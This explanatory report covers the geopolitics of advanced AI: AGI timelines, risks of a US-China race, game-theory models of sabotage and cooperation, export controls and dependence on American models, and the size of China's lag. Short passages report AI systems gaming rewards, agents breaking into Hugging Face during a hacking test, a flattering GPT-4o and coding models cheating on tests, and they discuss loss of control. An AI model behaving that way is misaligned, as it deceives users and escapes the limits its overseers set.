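Their best-known opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

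The two sides differ little about the next few years. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that most people would still have jobs in early 2029, and that AI would not yet be discovering new science by itself. The last forecast already looks too cautious, since AI systems proved major new results in mathematics in 2026. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. Slow adoption before strong AGI would fit either view, so the better test is whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI does more of it.

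## The view that the race itself is the main danger

Some writers worry less about which country leads in AI than about what governments and companies will do to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for a state that races to superintelligence. A rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI they build.

### What racing adds to the risks of AI

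All three dangers could exist without a race, so the argument depends on racing making them worse.

Announcing a race for dominance in AI could make a country both more likely to be overtaken and worse off if it is. The announcement gives rivals a reason to try harder. Coming second in an ordinary technology is rarely a disaster, but it may be one if the winner means to dominate everyone else. As Rendall and colleagues point out, at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

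Without a race, AI might help to keep the peace, for example by making arms agreements easier to monitor. A race would push armies to automate faster and give leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to a machine, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Governments would also find it harder to judge each other's strength, and would more readily believe that a rival was about to get far ahead.

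Loss of control is only partly a result of racing. Developers don't yet know how to make sure an AI pursues the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Training rewards a system for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A careful developer with no competitors could still fail to solve this problem. But unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI. A race also leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

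A government that fears defeat may also accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. If two countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19%. With five countries, it would be 41%.

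### Cutting corners on safety

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies were already cutting corners in 2025. Outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but Brundage notes that if testing had improved, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, and they kept releasing models with obvious ones. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding models from several companies cheated on programming problems.

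The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Such a clause is reasonable for a company that doesn't want to lose to a less careful one, but together the clauses mean that the least careful company could lower the standard for everyone.

Security suffers too, which partly defeats the purpose of racing. Brundage cites a RAND study that found the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled government hackers. If a country races ahead with poor security, its rival may be able to steal the results of its research.

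Regulation could stop this within one country, because a rule that binds every company gives none of them an advantage. No regulator can bind companies in both the United States and China, so opponents of almost any safety rule can say that it helps the other side. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already make this argument. The administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying based on a race with China comes from the technology industry. Companies that would prefer fewer rules anyway have an interest in making this argument, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure against regulation comes from fear of China and how much from dislike of regulation itself.

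### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

War destroys things both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the outcome of a war should prefer a deal that reflects that outcome. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway, two of which apply to AI.

One difficulty is that each side knows things about itself that it cannot safely reveal. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had a much better idea of how good their army was, but telling the Russians how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A country with a new way to hack its rival's radars would have the same difficulty, because demonstrating the hack would let the rival fix the radars.

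The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides know the facts and would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way. Here is a simple example:

- Two countries both want something worth 100.
- The declining country would win a war today with 70% probability, but only 40% once its rival has better AI.
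- War costs each side 10.

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and so will leave it no more than the other 50. The declining country therefore does better to fight now. The rival would promise it 65 to prevent this, because a war today would bring the rival only 20. But the rival would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong enough to get 50 by fighting.

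The declining country prefers war here because its chances fall by 30 points, which is more than the 20 that the two countries together would lose by fighting. If its chances fell only to 60%, the rival could leave it as much as 70 and be no worse off than if they fought, so the two might well keep the peace.

The example assumes that both governments agree on the odds, and that a war now would permanently stop the shift. It also ignores anything the declining country could gain before the shift. In Powell (2004), the underlying conditions are that states have limited resources to offer each other now, that they cannot make binding promises about the future, and that power is shifting fast. All of this is questionable for AI. Nobody knows the odds, and bombing data centres might only delay a rival by a year or two.

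The result depends most on how much damage a war would do. If a nuclear war did each side damage worth 100, the declining country would expect 70 − 100 = −30 from fighting, so it would do better to give up the whole prize. The theory therefore predicts a nuclear war over AI only if leaders think losing the race would be about as bad as the war, or believe they can attack without starting one, perhaps through sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

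The theory also fits some past wars poorly, because fear of decline is one of several causes of war. It predicts that rising states will keep the peace, since they will be stronger later, but Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and fought anyway.

### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper by Philip Root, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the example below, each country can either cooperate or sabotage the other while racing ahead. The numbers, which are illustrative and not Root's, are the payoffs to the United States. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

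| Game | Both cooperate | Only the US sabotages | Only China sabotages | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a wonder weapon | 3 | 8 | −5 | 1 |
| With a shared catastrophic risk | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Root begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the United States and China play once. If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Root likewise finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

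Root then adds wonder weapons, which make it more tempting to sabotage a cooperative rival and more dangerous to cooperate. In the table, the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival rises from 1 point to 5.

Repeating the game usually helps, because a country that cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats and then sabotages forever. With the payoffs in the first row, this sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. With a wonder weapon, the chance has to be at least five in seven. If the weapon lets its owner win for good, the other country can never punish it, and repetition doesn't help at all. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but know that the other could shoot them in the back. Root, however, finds that repetition, like wonder weapons,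 makes competition in the AI race worse.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides some suggestive evidence. In the experiment, language models played a repeated game in which they could attack first. When the game had a fixed end, every observed match ended in conflict. Letting the models communicate made simultaneous attacks less common. Language models are not governments, but a race with a finish line might give governments a similar reason to stop cooperating as they neared it.

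The next addition is a preemptive strike, meant to come before the enemy's attack. Suppose a country would win 80% of the time by striking first and 40% by striking second, and that war again costs each side 10. By Fearon's formula, no peace is stable if the first-strike advantage (here 40 points) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (20). Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason that someone would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. A large first-strike advantage is more likely to make some other dispute harder to settle.

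Root's last game adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, or AI that humans cannot control. These risks can make cooperation rational. In the third row, both countries lose 2 points if either of them races. If China cooperates, the United States now gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by sabotaging, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage is also an equilibrium, because a country gets −1 if it joins the other in sabotage and −2 if it cooperates alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

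### How far do the payoffs decide the result?

The assumed payoffs determine nearly all of the result. If the wonder weapon and the shared risk are both present, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the shared loss is more than 5 points, so a loss of 2 is not enough. Nobody has measured the weapon's advantage or the shared loss, so a government's choice depends on what it believes about them. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses a model in which the outcome depends on how leaders weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Games of this kind can be used to work out the consequences of a belief about AI, but not to test whether it is true.

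The best choice also depends on whether the risk grows with the number of countries racing. In the third row it does not, so once China races, American restraint does nothing to reduce the damage. But suppose each country's programme causes a separate loss of 2 points for both countries. Each would then get −3 if both raced, which is worse than the −2 from holding back alone, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the other side did. The risk of losing control of AI may partly work this way, since a second rushed project adds another chance of disaster.

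In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) adds the condition that each side must be sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. That confidence is essential in a Stag Hunt, but it would matter much less if each project were dangerous enough regardless of what the other side did.

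### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, takes almost the opposite view to Brundage in the same volume. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period if governments could follow each other's progress through test results and computing power. AGI might then help them foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

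Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then fits Brundage's timetable better. If he is even roughly right, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty only slightly, and would mostly reduce the time for safety work.

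Kreps's proposal also requires the competitors to be open about their progress, but races tend to make people secretive. She acknowledges that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own, and suggests that the rivals open up in small, verifiable steps. This seems sensible, but it would work at least as well in a slower race.

A deeper problem is that a clearer view of a rival can be alarming. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, and American officials said so publicly. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this shortfall. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Kreps's remedy could prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. But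 it would do little to restrain a government that correctly saw it was about to be overtaken, and might even help it choose when to attack.

### The racers' reply

People who favour racing answer that if one country holds back, the other takes the lead. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long American lead to work on safety also depends on the United States staying ahead.

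Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States finish, and would then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. It also assumes the US government would want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as well as protect against one abroad.

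Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, states have a reason to race, but whoever is behind also has a reason to attack before the race ends. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites to keep out spies would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful has less reason to fear war, but also less reason to race.

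The racers' reply is a good argument against stopping alone, at least if China would carry on, but a much weaker one for going as fast as possible, since the American advantage in compute probably leaves some room to slow down. Some safety measures might not reduce the lead at all. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it too wanted to prevent a Soviet missile from being launched by accident or by a rogue officer. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason. This would be harder than sharing information about permissive action links, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army.

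## The view that AI will divide the world into dependent blocs and strengthen companies

Most countries will not build a frontier model, and they have little influence over how carefully others build theirs. They will buy or borrow AI from two great powers or a handful of companies, so they will have to stay on good terms with at least one of these suppliers. Some analysts think this dependence will be AI's main effect on world politics.

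### RAND's eight scenarios

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways AGI could change the world order. The scenarios differ in whether several actors build AGI at about the same time or one gets well ahead, and in who gains power as a result.

| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
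|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only large states and firms can build it. The United States and China try to deny each other chips and research, but both end up with roughly equal systems. Each then tries to make other countries dependent on its AGI. Automated drones, submarines and hacking tools make an accidental clash more likely, particularly around Taiwan and the South China Sea, and the two governments hardly cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its current advantage.

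The scenario "The New '90s" is named after the decade following the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no serious rival. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the United States decides who else may have it. The scenario assumes that the United States depends on other countries far less than it does now.

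"The Wild Frontier" assumes that AGI is cheap. Export controls fail, developers publish powerful models or thieves steal them, and companies, criminals and political radicals obtain AGI. Governments exhaust themselves responding. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI suits centralised governments best. China offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while unemployment and disinformation preoccupy the United States at home.

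Pavel and colleagues looked for the outcomes with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones, and revised them after interviewing 26 people, mostly AI experts. The table reflects an American point of view. Brazil, for example, might notice little difference between "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s", since it would rely on foreign AGI in both. The most important outcome for most countries may be one in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues mention this outcome but give it no column of its own, because such gains tend to favour one side.

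### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The department used an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

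Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded it had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its weaker Claude models stayed available. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Foreign users, even in allied countries, had to wait until the Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and got the models back the next day.

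Foreign customers had little way of knowing whether this would happen again. The government had not published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), and it was unclear what had persuaded officials to withdraw it (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The harm from such a cut-off depends mostly on whether the customer has a substitute ready. Suppose the best model lets a firm produce 10% more than the next best one would. If the firm loses the best model for 19 days a year and switches at once to the next best, it keeps about 95% of that gain. If its work stops during those 19 days, its gain over the year falls from 10% to about 4%, and with 33 days of lost work the gain disappears. The harm to an army could be greater than these averages suggest, because it might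 lose the model in the week it needs it most.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". When many countries rely on one hub, the government that controls it can cut them off or watch what they do there. One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure. Russia and China later built their own payment-messaging systems. The June order gives foreign governments a similar reason to look for alternatives to American models. The order was also imprecise, because it affected American customers too, but a company that checked its users' nationality could cut off only foreigners.

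Chips give their supplier slower leverage than hosted models do. A company can switch off a hosted model in hours, but chips a country has already installed normally keep working, and losing new supplies hurts the country more with each generation of chips it misses.

### Do AI companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in a 2021 essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, that the largest technology companies had become powers themselves because they set and enforce the rules of the digital world. Facebook and Twitter, for example, suspended President Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, though no court or law required it. In 2023 Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, extended the argument to AI and called for companies to join governments in negotiating rules for the technology. Denmark had already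 appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are investing at least $635 billion in 2026, roughly twice the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's annual military spending. But the companies' staff and many of their data centres are in the United States, where the government can forbid them to sell their products.

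Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the limits of the government's authority over AI companies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

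Anthropic was able to refuse, but it lost business by doing so, and a competitor took its place. The government could punish the company more easily than make it cooperate, and the armed forces were relying on Claude in Iran at the time. In June, officials who wanted to stop Anthropic from doing something succeeded the same day. The US government has much more power to halt an AI company than to direct one. It might gain the power to direct one if it took over AI development, as it does in "The New '90s".

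Foreign governments have less power over American AI companies than Washington does. A small country has little influence over which languages a model handles well, what it costs or which uses its developer forbids. The developer may matter more to that country than most states do, but Washington can overrule the developer, so the country depends on both.

### What middle powers can do

Governments that want to be less dependent can pool their computing power, control something the leaders need, use open-weight models or choose a patron.

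European countries could pool their resources, as the EU plans to do with its AI gigafactories. At the H100's price, the chips for all five sites would cost about $15 billion, and newer chips cost more. The members would also have to agree on where to build the sites and who may use them. Airbus shows that European countries can catch up with an American industry by working together, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, while AI developers replace their chips every few years. Pooling could give Europe a strong model of its own and more bargaining power as a customer, but Europe would still need American chips and the licences that go with them.

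A country that makes an essential input can threaten to withhold it. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, and Japan has many of the chemicals that chipmakers use. Carrying out the threat can be expensive, even though holding such a position costs little. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three of these chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Japanese producers lost sales as South Korean firms found other suppliers and began making more at home. The supplier may also depend on other countries. A company in San Diego makes the light source for ASML's most advanced machines, which helps explain why the Netherlands has gone along with American limits on selling them to China. Control of an input is probably most useful for deterring a larger power from cutting a country off, but the country still has to get its models and most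 of its chips from abroad.

Open-weight models are the cheapest option. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. It fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A ministry could run the model itself, and nobody abroad could switch it off. The ministry would still depend on foreign chips, and on a foreign developer, often a Chinese one, to publish the next version. The model might also contain political censorship or hidden flaws from its training. A downloaded model falls further behind newer ones every month, so this strategy works less well the faster AI improves.

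Qatar has chosen the United States as its patron. In November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The full 300,000 would be more than 12 times as many chips as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has, in a country of about three million people.

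In return, Qatar accepts rules on who may enter the data centres, who may use them remotely and how operators check their customers, and American officials will monitor compliance. The department links the deal to an economic partnership that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025. He valued the partnership at $1.2 trillion or more, over five times Qatar's annual economic output. A patron may also want its client to drop other suppliers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

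Countries outside such arrangements face more obstacles, such as the November 2026 licensing rule for chip sales to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under American export controls.

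Relying on a patron is the fastest way for a country to get large amounts of compute, but it also leaves the country most exposed if relations go bad. Most middle powers will probably combine strategies. A government could use an American model every day and keep an open-weight one in reserve. Having that reserve would have limited the damage in June 2026 and cost very little.

### Rival offers of technology and rules

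The United States wants other countries to buy American AI as a package. Trump ordered the creation of an export programme in July 2025, and the International Trade Administration (2026), part of the Commerce Department, called for proposals the following April. By July 2026 groups of companies had submitted 78 proposals, the International Trade Administration reported. They cover the "full stack", from hardware and data to models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications. The department chose its first 33 packages in November, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. American officials will offer these to foreign buyers as part of what the American AI Exports Program calls a "menu".

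A buyer that takes the whole package would find it hard to change suppliers later. But the department also planned to start accepting proposals for specific deals on 30 November, and these need to include only the parts the buyer wants. This should make American technology easier to sell and to mix with Chinese technology.

The AI Exports Program will change who depends on whom only if it leads to sales that would not have happened otherwise. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway, and want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy. Qatar could pay for its chips without help. Government financing would make more difference in a country that could not, where it might well compete with a Chinese offer. In August 2026, the State Department launched a separate programme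 for suppliers to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)).

China's offer puts more emphasis on giving other countries a say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai, and said that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping promoted it again at the Asia-Pacific summit that November. The proposal appeals to governments that resent American export controls, and China supports it with open-weight models that they can use. But Huawei is so short of chips that China has few to offer other countries.

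The United Nations has little technology to offer, but nearly every country is a member. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body can make binding rules, but the panel could help governments that have few AI experts and would otherwise rely on what suppliers tell them.

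These offers don't yet divide the world into two blocs, because buyers can combine them. A cloud company in Brazil can run a Chinese model on American chips, whereas during the Cold War few countries could buy fighter aircraft from one superpower and the missiles for them from the other. The November rule restricts selling computing power to Chinese companies, but its official summary does not mention Chinese models that other companies run. Separate blocs would become much more likely if Washington made its customers give up Chinese models, or if China began to export large numbers of chips.

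## How long does a lead in AI last?

A state could use superintelligence to dominate the others only if it stayed ahead long enough to turn its lead into power, or if the lead kept growing. If rivals always catch up within months, the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best, and a country that loses access to one supplier's models can soon get something as good from another. China's best models have been about seven months behind America's on average since 2023. The more reliable estimates of the gap in mid-2026 are around five or six months.

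### Measuring the gap

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. For each day, it calculates how much earlier an American model first outscored that day's best Chinese model. This gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In early 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap is similar to the one between the two countries.

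Estimates for individual Chinese models vary much more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in April, and did the same for a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the model was good enough that the American lead might have collapsed. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 measured how far Kimi K3 lagged on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

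| Chinese model | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's hacking tests | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests overall | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis's index, by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |

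### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests matters most. Developers can train for public benchmarks, many of which are now too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

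The same difference in ability could produce both results. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two, and every 400 points of ability multiply its odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times as good. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, but its lead should be less than three percentage points on a task that DeepSeek solves 97% of the time.

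Gaps in percent are hard to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% on a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The best models on such rankings score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change that prediction but would cut the gap to 1.6%.

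A lead measured in months is easier to understand, but its length depends on when the counting starts. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, which gives a lead of eight months. Epoch starts counting when another American model overtakes the one China has matched. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro clearly overtook GPT-5 in November 2025, so a Chinese model as good as GPT-5 in late April 2026 would be about five months behind.

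### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up.

Other tests do not support this. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is unusually strong. On difficult mathematics, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 gives it a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that range matches Epoch's score for an American model from December 2025, and the top matches its score for one from late April 2026, so the real lag could be anywhere from under three months to about seven.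 The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that an unofficial score puts the model exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

The gap was particularly clear in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

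Even in hacking, open models had been catching up with closed ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the British institute's finding that the best open models before Kimi K3 were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

By mid-November, American models held the top three places on Artificial Analysis's index, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A few days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. That comparison is little help in estimating how many months GLM-5.4 is behind the leading American models.

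### How followers catch up

The follower has an easier job than the leader because it already knows what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not explain how to train one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its method, so everyone else could copy it. American companies now publish less about their best models, but researchers still change jobs and rivals can study what a new product does. Experience also matters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's results mainly to skill, and notes that the team has worked on its series of models since 2021.

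Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is a more direct way to copy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distillation on a far larger scale, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

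*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of training on American models. In private talks that July, Chinese officials had already called distillation, which trains one model on another's output, a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

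Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation cannot replace ordinary training. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, they would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to train its earlier model Kimi K2. But a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably in the last stages of training, when it learns to reason and use tools.

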